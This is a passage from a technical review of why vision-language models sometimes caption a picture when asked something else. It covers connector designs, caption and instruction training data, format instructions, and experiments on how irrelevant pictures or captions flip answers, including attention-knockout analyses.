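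After this training, Lee and colleagues turned reasoning on and gave the models questions from MMMU-Pro. Only 19% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses contained any reasoning, compared with 26% for the 8-billion model, 81% for the 14-billion model and 62% for the 32-billion model. On a set of simpler visual tasks, the smallest model never reasoned.

The language models' weights had not changed, so the cause had to be in the picture vectors. These vectors represented what was in the picture, but they also acted like an instruction to answer immediately, and in the smaller models they usually overrode the real instruction. Lee and colleagues also compare them to an instruction, and add that a stronger prompt can override this kind of behaviour. A further round of training that rewarded reasoning and correct answers restored the reasoning.

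This experiment did not count descriptions, and the models did answer the questions. But the picture and the instruction enter the model in the same row of input vectors, and if picture vectors can act as an instruction not to reason, they can presumably also act as an instruction to write a caption. A connector trained only on captions would have ample opportunity to learn to produce such vectors.

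### Comparing connectors on the same data

Studies of connectors have reached conflicting conclusions. *LLaVA-UHD v4* cites Honeybee, which attributed large gains to a connector that preserves the picture's layout, and MM1, which found that the choice of connector hardly mattered compared with the picture's resolution and the number of vectors. Many comparisons also fail to separate the effect of the connector from that of the data. Two recent studies avoid this problem and test models at different stages of training.

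Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, trained seven existing kinds of connector and a new one of their own between the same frozen encoder and the same frozen Vicuna, using only captions. These are the results for most of them, with CIDEr multiplied by 100 to match the scores above:

| Connector | Captions (CIDEr) | COCO-QA (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 28.6 | 21.3 | 61.7 |
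| Two-layer network, as in LLaVA-1.5 | 46.9 | 33.5 | 66.8 |
| Two-layer-style network on merged 2 × 2 blocks of patches | 51.1 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional network, as in Honeybee | 23.0 | 23.9 | 73.9 |
| 32 queries, as in BLIP-2 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 59.3 |
| SAVERA | 56.2 | 36.1 | 82.9 |

Simplicity doesn't predict the ranking. The single linear layer did worse than the slightly larger two-layer network on every test, and the query-based connector did badly. The most complicated design, SAVERA, came first on all three tests, although its builders compared it with their own versions of other people's connectors. Like InstructBLIP, SAVERA also uses the prompt to adjust the picture vectors.

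Neither question test can detect image-dominated answers reliably. The answers in COCO-QA are objects, numbers, colours or locations, and the scoring checks whether the output contains the right word, so a description that happens to contain it could pass. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture. Its scoring program counts the output as "no" if the first sentence contains a negation and as "yes" otherwise. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", so a model that described every picture would score about 50%. The connector with merged patches scored 57.2%, which isn't far above that, but a model that answered the questions with "yes" too often would get the same score.

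The printed examples suggest a different problem. One question asks what is decorated for the family celebration, and the answer is the cake. With several connectors, Vicuna replied "Decorated", or that the celebration was decorated with a variety of items. Shen and colleagues call such replies less relevant descriptions, but they mostly repeat the question, and Vicuna could have written them without the picture. The same models answered black, purple or brown when asked for the colour of some blue luggage. Although trained only on captions, they still tried to answer, which fits the results from Merullo and colleagues' linear layer.

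In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) compared connectors after instruction tuning on the same 665,000 examples. With a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, a linear connector averaged 39.9 over 16 tests and a two-layer network averaged 41.6. Then, instead of first training the connector on captions, they calculated its starting values with a formula that matches the average and spread of the picture vectors to those of the word vectors. With this start, the linear connector averaged 44.7 and the two-layer network 44.2.

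Across seven pairings of encoder and language model, the formula gave 96% to 106% of the score from caption training. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the caption stage mainly moves the picture vectors into a range that the language model can work with. A builder who worries about what captions teach can apparently skip that stage, though some models then become slightly worse at reading text and charts. In *MS-Resampler* (2026), changing the connector also made little difference overall. Two versions of a more elaborate design averaged 99.6% and 99.8% of the unmodified model's score.

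These differences of a point or two are much smaller than the 15 points that InstructBLIP gained on iVQA from giving its connector the question as input. One likely reason is that InstructBLIP's language model was frozen, whereas Gröger and colleagues trained theirs along with the connector. A language model can adapt to a mediocre connector while training on varied instructions, but not if it is frozen.

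## Changing what the model is trained on

Training on captions doesn't teach a model to use the instruction, because the right output depends only on the picture. The obvious remedy is training data in which the right output also depends on what the user asks. Developers have produced such data in several ways, but one of the cheapest made models answer almost everything in a word or two.

### Several requests about one picture

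GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data without looking at the pictures. It worked from captions that people had written and from lists of where the objects were, and it produced conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. For the photo of the market stall, data like this might include three requests:

- "What colour is the seller's apron?"
- "Describe the photo in detail."
- "Why might the seller have put the tomatoes at the front?"

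The right responses are completely different, so the model needs the request to choose among them. The three kinds make up about 37%, 15% and 49% of LLaVA's 158,000 examples. Suppose every picture came with all three kinds in those proportions, and the response always showed which kind of request it answered. Using the instruction would then lower the loss by at least

−(0.37 · log₂ 0.37 + 0.15 · log₂ 0.15 + 0.49 · log₂ 0.49) ≈ 1.4 bits

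per response. The real saving should be larger, because two conversational questions about the same stall also have different answers.

The audio model SALMONN learned to tell its training tasks apart but still failed on new ones. LLaVA's data had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote most of the questions specifically for each picture, so a model couldn't rely on recognising a dozen fixed requests.

According to Vo, training on varied requests about pictures is now a standard step, and recent datasets also include structured output formats and the use of tools such as web search. The datasets have also grown much larger. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) draws on two datasets, of about 22 million and 24 million instruction examples, which together are nearly 300 times the size of LLaVA's.

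### When every training answer is short

Before GPT-4, researchers had paid people to write answers to hundreds of thousands of questions about pictures. The resulting datasets are accurate and broad, but the answers are terse. When the picture shows a book cover and the question is who wrote the book, the answer in one dataset is "L. frank baum".

InstructBLIP was trained on 1.6 million examples, many of them with terse answers, and it led many of the standard tests of its time. But Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* that it came second to last on a site where users rated models' replies. They blame the terse answers, and note that the last-place model, Multimodal-GPT, was also trained on existing datasets that hadn't been rewritten. Multimodal-GPT's builders, however, say they left out the datasets with short answers, so short answers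 can't be the whole reason for its ranking.

If a user asks how to cook the aubergines and the model writes "roast", the answer is too terse to be helpful, but it isn't image-dominated, because it depends on the question. Terse and image-dominated answers may still have a common cause: the model has learned to produce one kind of output whenever there is a picture. Chen and colleagues say this about captions too. In their view, a connector trained only on captions learns a hidden prompt that encourages captioning, and "the model would prefer to give an image caption" even when the instruction asks a question. This directly describes image-dominated answers, though they report no experiment that measures it. Lee and colleagues later found that picture vectors can similarly act like an instruction to skip reasoning.

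*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, traced InstructBLIP's short answers to two causes. The training prompts didn't make clear what form the answer should take, since a line such as "Q: … A: …" could call for a word or a paragraph. InstructBLIP's training also kept the language model frozen, which left the connector to control the length of the answers. LLaVA-1.5's training therefore included the language model, and its short-answer questions ended with a request to answer in "a single word or phrase".

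To see why such a small addition could help, suppose nine in ten training questions have short answers, one in ten has a long answer, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them. A model that fits this data perfectly gives a short answer 90% of the time, even to a user who wants a conversation. If every question with a short answer ends with the extra request, questions without it always have long answers, so the model can learn to be brief only when the user asks.

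InstructBLIP had tried much the same thing, with prompts that asked for an answer as short as possible. Chen and colleagues think this failed because most of the training answers were short, so the model learned to ignore the instruction. That is plausible, because if 95% of answers are short, knowing which ones should be short saves at most 0.29 bits per answer, the same as in the example of the bananas that are nearly always yellow. The frozen language model is an equally plausible reason. One could test the two explanations by varying the share of short answers, with the language model frozen in some runs and trained in others.

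### Rewriting the answers

Chen and colleagues changed the answers instead of the questions. They wanted a model that could turn "L. frank baum" into "The Wonderful Wizard of Oz was written by L. Frank Baum", but had no large set of such pairs to train it on. They made the pairs by taking well-written responses from existing data and damaging them, partly by having a language model make them curt and partly by deleting or shuffling words at random. They then trained a version of OpenFlamingo on 255,000 examples to restore the originals. The resulting model, Polite Flamingo, rewrote answers from 37 datasets. It sometimes changed an answer's meaning or invented details, so they filtered the rewrites, which left 970,000 of 1.17 million examples.

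They used the rewritten answers to train a second model, Clever Flamingo, in three stages. The first stage trained a LoRA adapter in the language model, mostly on text-only instructions and LLaVA's data. The second froze the adapter and trained only the connector, on the rewritten answers. The third repeated the first with smaller adjustments.

Chen and colleagues also tried variations on this recipe. The accuracy figures below are averages over question-answering datasets, measured after the second stage:

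| Version | Datasets seen in training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers | 28.7% | 37.2% |
| Original short answers | 29.3% | 37.3% |
| Rewritten answers, first stage skipped | 28.7% | 33.3% |

Rewriting the answers improved "politeness", the score from a separate model that predicts which replies people prefer, but did not improve accuracy. The politeness score dropped considerably when the researchers used the original answers. An accuracy test can therefore miss the fault completely, which would explain why InstructBLIP did so badly with users despite doing so well on tests.

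The politeness score also fell during the second stage, even though that stage used the rewritten answers, and recovered in the third. The language model and its adapter were frozen during the second stage, so the connector alone must have changed the style of the replies.

The predicted preferences favoured Clever Flamingo over the smaller InstructBLIP 73% of the time, but over the smaller LLaVA only 43% of the time, even though LLaVA had far less instruction data. For style, at least, a small set of GPT-4 responses worked better than a million from a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. MiniGPT-4, which had trained on only 3,500 instructions, did about as badly as InstructBLIP, so the score isn't purely a measure of terseness.

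### Four matched training sets

The studies above changed several things at once. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built training sets that differ only in whether they contain pictures and whether they specify the format the model should use.

They took 5,000 photographs from COCO and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, describe each one. They also picked 100 format instructions from an existing test for language models. For each photograph, GPT-4 wrote a question, an answer in the required format, and one that ignored it. An earlier Japanese version of the study, *大規模視覚言語モデルに関する指示追従能力の検証* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2024), gives an example with three skiers. The question asks for the key features of the scene in exactly six bullet points. The answer that ignores the format is a numbered list.

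This gave four training sets of 5,000 examples:

| | With format instructions | Without format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photo, format, question, formatted answer | Photo, question, ordinary answer |
| Written descriptions | Description, format, question, formatted answer | Description, question, ordinary answer |

The data are a little noisy. When the researchers checked 100 of the examples with photographs and format instructions, 95% of the questions and answers matched the picture, but only 83% of the answers were in the requested format.

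Shiono and colleagues started with two instruction-following language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the sets with photographs, they put each language model into the LLaVA-1.5 architecture and trained it together with the connector. For the sets with descriptions, they trained the language model alone. They also trained a version of each model on LLaVA's own instruction data, in which they had found no explicit format instructions.

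The test used nine collections of short texts, each with two possible labels. Some involve judging the sentiment of a film review, and others involve deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The prompt tells the model which word to output in each case, and this word comes in three varieties:

- *Natural*: output "positive" for a positive review.
- *Neutral*: output "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one.
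- *Unnatural*: output "negative" for a positive review, and "positive" for a negative one.

A model that relies on habit can pass the natural version but will fail the unnatural one. There were 22,290 natural items, 44,580 neutral ones and 22,290 unnatural ones. The method comes from *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), which found that larger text-only models generally did better with natural and neutral labels but differed widely in how they handled unnatural ones. Some of the models therefore already struggled with swapped labels before anyone added pictures.

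The main results are comparisons between the training sets:

- Nearly every version did worse than the language model it started from. The one exception was Llama 2-Chat trained on descriptions with format instructions.
- The versions trained on LLaVA's data declined markedly.
- With photographs, training with format instructions gave higher scores than training without them.
- With descriptions only, format instructions helped in the same way.

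Llama 2-Chat got worse after training on written descriptions and ordinary answers, even without a vision encoder or connector. So at least part of the loss that builders see when they add vision comes from further training on data that never specifies a format, rather than from vision itself.

### Right answers in the wrong form

What did the models lose? The score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the output's words that belong to the correct label, and recall is the share of the label's words that appear in the output:

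F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In a printed example, the prompt allows only the output "positive" or "negative", but the version trained on LLaVA's data writes "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". The scoring program drops "the" and counts the remaining six words, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/7, or 29%. The label is correct, but the answer loses 71% of the marks because it is a full sentence. Answers like this could account for much of the decline in F1.

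Shiono and colleagues then mixed their 5,000 photographs with format instructions into LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total. F1 rose for both language models. They also report recall, averaged over the three kinds of label, and scores on the sixty-question test that LLaVA's builders designed:

| Language model | Training data | Recall | Sixty-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA's data | 49.9% | 50.4% |
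| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA's data plus format examples | 59.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaVA's data | 66.9% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaVA's data plus format examples | 67.4% | 49.0% |

For Llama 3.1, the right label appeared about as often with the format examples as without them, so most of the gain in F1 must have come from leaving out unnecessary words. For Llama 2-Chat, recall also rose by ten points. Shiono and colleagues describe recall as high before the examples were added, but a model naming one of the two labels at random would get the same 49.9%. A model could also get that score by doing well on the natural labels and badly on the swapped ones, and the average doesn't show which happened.

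The format examples don't just teach brevity, since six bullet points about skiers make a fairly long answer. What they add is easier to see if we divide the instruction q into a question, a, and a format, f. The information it carries then splits in two:

I(q; y | x) = I(a; y | x) + I(f; y | x, a)

LLaVA's varied questions make the first term large. Its data has no format instructions, so the second term is zero and training doesn't teach the model to attend to format. Consistent with this, the version trained on LLaVA's data answered the question about the film review but did not follow the rule about the output.

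### A blank white picture

All nine test collections are text only, with no pictures for the models to describe. In the 2024 version, Shiono and colleagues gave the vision-language models a blank white picture with every item, which they list as a limitation. The 2025 version uses the same nine collections and mentions no picture at test time.

The study therefore measures what the models lost in training, not how a picture affects their answers. It corresponds to the grey-picture control in the twenty-picture test. A model could pass it perfectly and still reply to a real photograph with a caption, as the invented Model A did. But these models did worse even without a picture, which rules out the explanation that the language model keeps all its ability to follow instructions and only the picture interferes.

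The two versions of the study also differ on which training set best preserves the original model's performance. In the 2024 version, only the Llama 2-Chat model trained on photographs with format instructions did not fall below the original overall. In the 2025 version, only the model trained on descriptions with format instructions did not. The researchers had changed the connector and the learning rate, among other things, between the two versions. Format instructions helped in both, but the effect of including pictures in the training data seems small enough for such changes to reverse it.

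### Instructions without pictures

If the decline can happen without pictures, the repair may be possible without them too. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They first trained a connector like LLaVA-1.5's on 595,000 captioned pictures, keeping the language model frozen. They then trained the language model on 80,000 text-only examples from five datasets, covering question answering and common-sense reasoning. The connector did not change during this stage, so it was trained only on captioned pictures.

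For comparison, they replaced some of the text with questions about pictures, and also tried the proportions of text and pictures used for LLaVA and for Cambrian-1, another open model. They tested every version on nine datasets that were not in the training data. Four are text-only, four have pictures, and ScienceQA has both kinds of question. These are the average scores on the first two groups:

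| Second-stage training | Llama 2, text | Llama 2, pictures | Vicuna, text | Vicuna, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 43.3 |
| Text only | 74.4 | 49.5 | 74.9 | 51.3 |
| Text with some pictures | 74.3 | 56.2 | 74.9 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA's proportions (6% text) | 70.1 | 54.9 | 71.7 | 55.4 |
| Cambrian-1's proportions (25% text) | 72.2 | 56.2 | 74.3 | 53.0 |

Text-only training raised the scores on picture questions by 12.8 points for Llama 2 and 8.0 for Vicuna. On ScienceQA, Llama 2's score rose from 43.6% to 70.8%. Vicuna, which already followed written instructions, scored higher than Llama 2 on picture questions before any second-stage training.

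The individual tests give a less rosy picture of what carried over. For Llama 2:

| Test with pictures | No second stage | Text only | Text with some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 24.8 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| GQA (photos) | 23.5 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 32.0 | 41.8 | 45.0 |
| POPE (is this object there?) | 66.7 | 69.6 | 82.8 |

More than half of the total gain came from AI2D, a multiple-choice test on which the untrained model scored about as well as it would have by guessing among four options. People and models can answer some school science questions without the diagram, so the model may have learned mainly to choose an option and then relied on what it already knew. Running the tests without the pictures would have settled this, but Tu and colleagues didn't do that.

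POPE is harder to pass without looking at the picture, and there the text-only training added only 2.9 points. The POPE figures are F1 scores, and half of the questions have the answer "yes". A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. If the scoring program counted any output without a negation as "yes", as the one in the comparison of connectors did, a model that described every picture would get the same score. Judging by its starting score, then, Llama 2 may have been captioning before the second stage, or it may just have been agreeing with everything.

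These results seem to conflict with SALMONN, where training on text-only stories failed to stop the model from transcribing and captioning. The likely explanation is that caption training changed different parts of the model, as in the comparison with LLaMA-Adapter V2. In SALMONN it changed an adapter inside the language model, while in Tu and colleagues' work it changed only the connector. Text-only instructions apparently carry over to pictures as long as caption training hasn't already changed the language model, although no one has tested this by comparing the two setups on the same data.

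### How many pictures the data need

Tu and colleagues also varied the share of pictures in steps of 12.5 percentage points while keeping the total at 80,000 examples. For Llama 2, the first step, from no pictures to 12.5%, improved scores on picture questions more than any later step. Results were best when pictures made up between 25% and 75% of the examples, and worse with pictures alone.

They suggest that text helps because it is more varied, and found that two random questions from their text data resembled each other less than two from their picture data. But they used five text datasets and only two with pictures, so this difference may reflect their choice of datasets more than a general difference between text and picture data.

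They say pictures make up a small share of their preferred mixture, roughly 12.5%. That fits the number of tokens they report for Llama 2, but not for Vicuna. Training on text alone took 10.1 million tokens, and training with LLaVA's proportions, 94% pictures, took 46.4 million. Vicuna's mixture took 29.4 million, which implies about 50% pictures. The claim that a few pictures are enough therefore rests mostly on the Llama 2 results.

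Training a model on more questions about pictures doesn't guarantee that it will use the pictures. *V-GIFT* (2026) notes that a model can partly solve many of the tasks in current instruction data from language alone, which encourages the opposite fault, answering without using the picture. The paper makes 3 to 10% of the examples tasks that require the picture, such as working out how far it has been rotated. This consistently improved results on tests of detailed visual perception. The rotation task has a written instruction and a short answer that depends entirely on the picture, so it trains the model to use the instruction and the picture together.

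A more radical option is to leave written instructions out of the image training. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it on medical images with a set of learned vectors in place of the instruction. When a user asks something, the system replaces these vectors with the written request. Presumably, this is meant to remove habits the model would otherwise pick up from the training data. If it works, the model could be trained on captions without learning to write one for every request.

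Varying what the instructions demand does more to keep a model responsive to them than adding pictures. A few thousand examples with explicit formats made a measurable difference, and text-only examples produced much of the benefit when the language model had not been trained on captions. The POPE scores suggest that pictures are still necessary for teaching the model to see. Pictures are probably also necessary when a model has already learned to caption, as SALMONN's repair suggests.

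## Experiments that add or remove a picture

If pictures interfere with a model's answers, attaching one to a question that doesn't need it should turn some right answers wrong. Researchers can check this without retraining the model by changing only the picture.

Almost all of the questions in the experiments so far are multiple-choice or yes/no, and the researchers record only which option the model picks, often by comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters. A model that would have written "A man in a green apron stands behind a market stall" still gives one of the letters A to D a higher probability than the rest, and that letter counts as its answer. The results can therefore show that a picture affects the model's answer, but not that the model would describe the picture instead of answering.

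### An unrelated photo next to a written question

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written questions from MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Each question came with an image of random pixels, a solid black or white image, or a real photo of something unrelated. The baseline was the question with random pixels, not the question on its own.

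They define a flip as any change in the option the model picks when the picture changes, which is broader than a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a photo turns ten right answers wrong, six wrong answers right, and four wrong answers into other wrong ones. Then 20 answers have flipped, but accuracy has fallen by only four points. The published tables give accuracy, so they understate how often a photo changed the answer. These are some of the results for OpenBookQA:

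| Model | Random pixels | Solid black | Unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 46.3% | 45.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.6% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4% | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 89.5% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

The unrelated photo lowered the accuracy of all 15 models. Compared with random pixels, the average fall was 3.6 points on OpenBookQA and 1.5 on MMLU. On OpenBookQA, 14 of the 15 models did slightly better with a black picture than with random pixels, so the fall came mostly from the photo's content and not from the presence of a picture. The exact sizes are a little uncertain, because another table in the same paper puts Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fall on OpenBookQA at 8.4 points instead of 5.3.

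Screenshots of phone apps lowered accuracy more than photos did. With a screenshot attached, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 85.9% to 69.3%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 62.4% to 50.2%. Screenshots usually contain a lot of text, though, and that irrelevant text may have caused some of the drop.

### Checking which input holds the answer

A supposedly unrelated photo might happen to support one of the options, and a question that supposedly needs a photo might be answerable from its caption. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, built a dataset that rules out most such cases. They started with captioned pictures of four kinds (photos, charts, paintings and medical scans) and made each question in three steps:

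1. An advanced model, either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a four-option question whose answer was in only one of the two inputs. For a text question, it first added a fact to the caption, such as that a park is in Honolulu.
2. The model answered the question with the picture only, with the caption only, and with both.
3. The researchers kept a text question if the model was right with the caption and with both inputs, but wrong with the picture alone. For a picture question, they required the reverse.

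This removed 74.5% of the 14,373 candidates. Two of the researchers then checked 250 of the remaining questions by hand and judged that about 97% had the answer in only one input.

Zhou and colleagues measure a *distraction rate*, the share of a model's right answers that turn wrong when irrelevant input is added to the relevant input. In the example above, ten of the 60 right answers turned wrong, so the rate is 16.7%. The rate doesn't count the six answers that the photo corrected, so it can be much larger than the drop in accuracy. When captions accompanied the picture questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 128 right answers and gained 107. Its distraction rate was 13.6%, but its accuracy fell by only one point.

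On the text questions, adding the picture made at most 0.5% of any model's right answers wrong. This is weak evidence that pictures do little harm, because the questions were very easy. All seven models scored about 99% or more from the caption alone. For example, if the question is which city a park is in and the caption includes "Honolulu", the model can copy the answer.

The researchers therefore assembled a harder set of 4,757 questions from existing tests. The text questions come from reading-comprehension exams, and each has an irrelevant picture whose caption resembles the passage. The picture questions require general knowledge about a photo, and each has an irrelevant caption. They removed the 9.6% of added captions that gave away or contradicted an answer. The results were:

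| Model | Right from text alone | Of these, flipped by a picture | Right from picture alone | Of these, flipped by a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66% | 8.8% | 85% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 74% | 5.6% | 86% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 82% | 3.6% | 96% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 85% | 2.3% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90% | 1.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91% | 0.7% | 90% | 2.8% |
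| InternVL3-8B | 96% | 2.3% | 96% | 1.5% |

Adding an irrelevant picture made between 0.7% and 8.8% of correct text-only answers wrong. The models tested all place the picture's vectors in the same sequence as the words, so the comparison can't show whether a different connector design would help.

### Why the weaker input is easier to disturb

Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately seven models answer from text and from pictures, and how often irrelevant pictures disturb their text answers and irrelevant captions their picture answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B is 19.1 points more accurate from pictures than from text, and its distraction rate is 3.5 points lower on picture questions than on text questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 1.1 points more accurate from text, and its distraction rate is 2.2 points higher on picture questions. Across the seven models, the more a model's accuracy favors text over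 pictures, the higher its distraction rate tends to be on picture questions relative to text questions (r = +0.86).

Seven models is a small sample. If we treat them as independent, the 95% range for r runs from about 0.3 to 0.98, and several of them are close relatives. Leaving out any one model still gives a correlation above 0.79, however, and a broader comparison supports the pattern. Zhou and colleagues plotted the distraction rate against accuracy for 70 combinations of model, type of material and relevant input, and the points fell near a line:

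distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy (both in percent)

They also shrank the pictures in the picture questions. This made the same model less accurate, and its distraction rate rose along much the same line. Some other difference between the models, such as their training data, is therefore less likely to explain the pattern.

This is probably because a weaker model is less sure of the answers it gets right. Before adding a caption, Zhou and colleagues measured the margin on each picture question, which is how far the right option's score was ahead of the next best. Answers with small margins were much more likely to flip. If we take one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller margin 87% of the time on the original questions and 92% of the time on the harder ones.

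Chance alone could produce much of this. Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B answers some of the text questions reliably and picks at random on the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. To score 66%, it would have to answer about 55% reliably and get another 11% right by chance. If any added picture makes it pick at random again, three-quarters of the answers it got right by chance turn wrong, which is about 13% of all its right answers. The observed rate was 8.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same calculation gives 2.5%, and the observed rate was 0.7%. These models pick the most probable option instead of a random one, but when two options are nearly tied, almost any change in the input can change which one they pick.

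A control experiment suggests that this accounts for roughly half of the effect. On the original picture questions, real captions flipped an average of 7.8% of right answers, while meaningless filler text of the same length flipped 3.6%. The text questions had no similar control with blank pictures. Guessing can't fully explain those results either, because InternVL3-8B lost 2.3% of its right text answers to irrelevant pictures, and by the calculation guessing would account for only about 1%.

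This account concerns a model's confidence in a particular answer, whereas the predictive-weight account concerns how much the model learned to rely on each input during training. Both could be true, since a model that has learned to rely on pictures may also be less confident in what it reads.

### Do models trust text more than pictures?

Plenty of evidence suggests that pictures are not the main source of trouble. Cai and colleagues also asked their 15 models what a photo showed, but first gave them a sentence that falsely linked one of the wrong options to the photo. On the photo set Mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points. InstructBLIP-7B fell from 92.0% to 13.6%. Large or recent models lost much less accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-110B fell from 98.4% to 93.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 99.3% to 97.2%.

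A false sentence about a photo isn't comparable to an unrelated photo, however, because it contradicts the right answer. Cai and colleagues also tried a fairer match, true but unrelated scientific facts. These lowered accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by an average of 2.0 points, while an unrelated photo lowered accuracy on the two sets of written questions by 3.6 and 1.5 points. These results give little sign that irrelevant text lowers accuracy more than an irrelevant photo does. The photo questions were easier, though, which probably made the answers to them harder to disrupt.

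Zhou and colleagues draw the same distinction. A contradiction tests which input a model relies on, and irrelevant material tests how easily it gets distracted. They argue that whether pictures or captions distract more depends on the model. On the harder set, pictures were clearly more disruptive than captions for four models, captions were more disruptive for two, and InternVL3-8B was close to even. Their results also suggest that a study could conclude that pictures barely affect text answers simply by using text questions as easy as the one about Honolulu.

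Text did more damage for every open model on a third set of questions, with captions that a person wrote to tempt the model into a particular wrong answer without stating it. These captions flipped an average of 27.4% of correct picture answers. Zhou and colleagues also gave the questions to two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the captions flipped 11.7% and 9.1% of their correct picture answers. The set had only 63 picture questions, so those two rates come from about seven and five answers.

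The dispute has limited bearing on image-dominated answers because a caption is not an instruction. A model can rely on a caption rather than a picture and still fail to do what the user asked. The harder text questions are more relevant because they show that an irrelevant picture can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. For the better models, this happened on only a few percent of questions.

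### Following an irrelevant picture through the layers

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant pictures affect a model's answers. They took questions about a single picture and added up to five other pictures that were no help in answering them. They tested three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 9,052 questions from five sets, covering things like counting and the positions of objects. They asked each question several times with the options in different orders.

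Five extra pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, while five black pictures of the same size lowered it by 3.2. Black pictures take up as many input positions, so about three-quarters of the loss came from what the extra pictures showed and the rest from the longer input.

Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which picture to use recovered little of the accuracy it lost when extra pictures were added. Five extra pictures lowered its accuracy from 80.5% to 67.4%, and a prompt that named the relevant picture and told the model to ignore the others raised it only to 69.7%. But the new prompt also seems to have lowered accuracy by itself, since with one extra picture the model scored 74.2% with it and 76.8% without it. Going from one extra picture to five lowered accuracy by 9.4 points with the ordinary prompt and by 4.5 with the new one, so naming the picture may have helped more than the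 2.3-point gain suggests. Removing the other pictures after the model had chosen the right one fully restored its accuracy.

To trace the interference, Huynh and colleagues used *attention knockouts* on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A knockout stops some positions in the input from taking in information from others, and works like this:

1. Find questions that the model answers correctly with one picture and incorrectly with five extra ones. There were 2,323 of these. An answer counted as correct only if it was right in every order of the options.
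2. Choose which links to cut, for example those that carry information from the extra pictures to the words of the question.
3. In the chosen layers, set the attention scores for these links to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the links get no weight, and the remaining weights grow to sum to one.
4. Run the model again and count how many answers are now correct.
5. Do the same with 4,118 questions that the model had answered correctly despite the extra pictures, to see how much the cut damages.

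Suppose a word in the question gives 30% of its attention to the relevant picture, 50% to the extra pictures and 20% to other text. Cutting the links to the extra pictures changes these shares to 60%, 0% and 40%. The cut doesn't change the model's weights or remove any other links.

These are the results of cutting links in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28, counting from zero:

| Links cut | Failures repaired | Right answers broken |
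|---|---|---|
| From the extra pictures to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From the extra pictures to the text after them | 47% | 5% |
| From the extra pictures to the final position only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier input to each picture | 10% | 57% |

The final position is where the model produces its answer. Cutting its direct links to the extra pictures repaired almost none of the failures, while cutting its links to all the text repaired nearly half. So the extra pictures must have done most of their damage by first changing the vectors at the question's words, which the final position then used. Osaka and colleagues' knockouts suggested that useful content takes a similar route.

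The choice of layers also matters. Cutting the same links to the text in all 28 layers repaired 57% of failures, only ten points more than cutting them in just the nine middle layers. Cuts in the early layers repaired 8 to 33%, depending on the set of questions, and cuts in the late layers repaired 5 to 13%.

The 10% for links between pictures is less informative because that cut also applied to the relevant picture and blocked the system text at the start of the input. It broke more than half of the right answers, so it may have damaged the model in other ways. The first two rows of the table give a better estimate. Cutting the extra pictures off from everything, including the other pictures, repaired nine points more than cutting them off from the text alone. Links between pictures therefore seem to matter, but much less than links to the text.

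This is the most direct evidence that a picture can interfere with how a model represents a question, but it comes from one model, and every question in the study needed a picture. Pairing a prompt such as "Name the capital of Peru" with an irrelevant photo would show whether the same links disturb answers that don't need a picture.

### Training for the same answer

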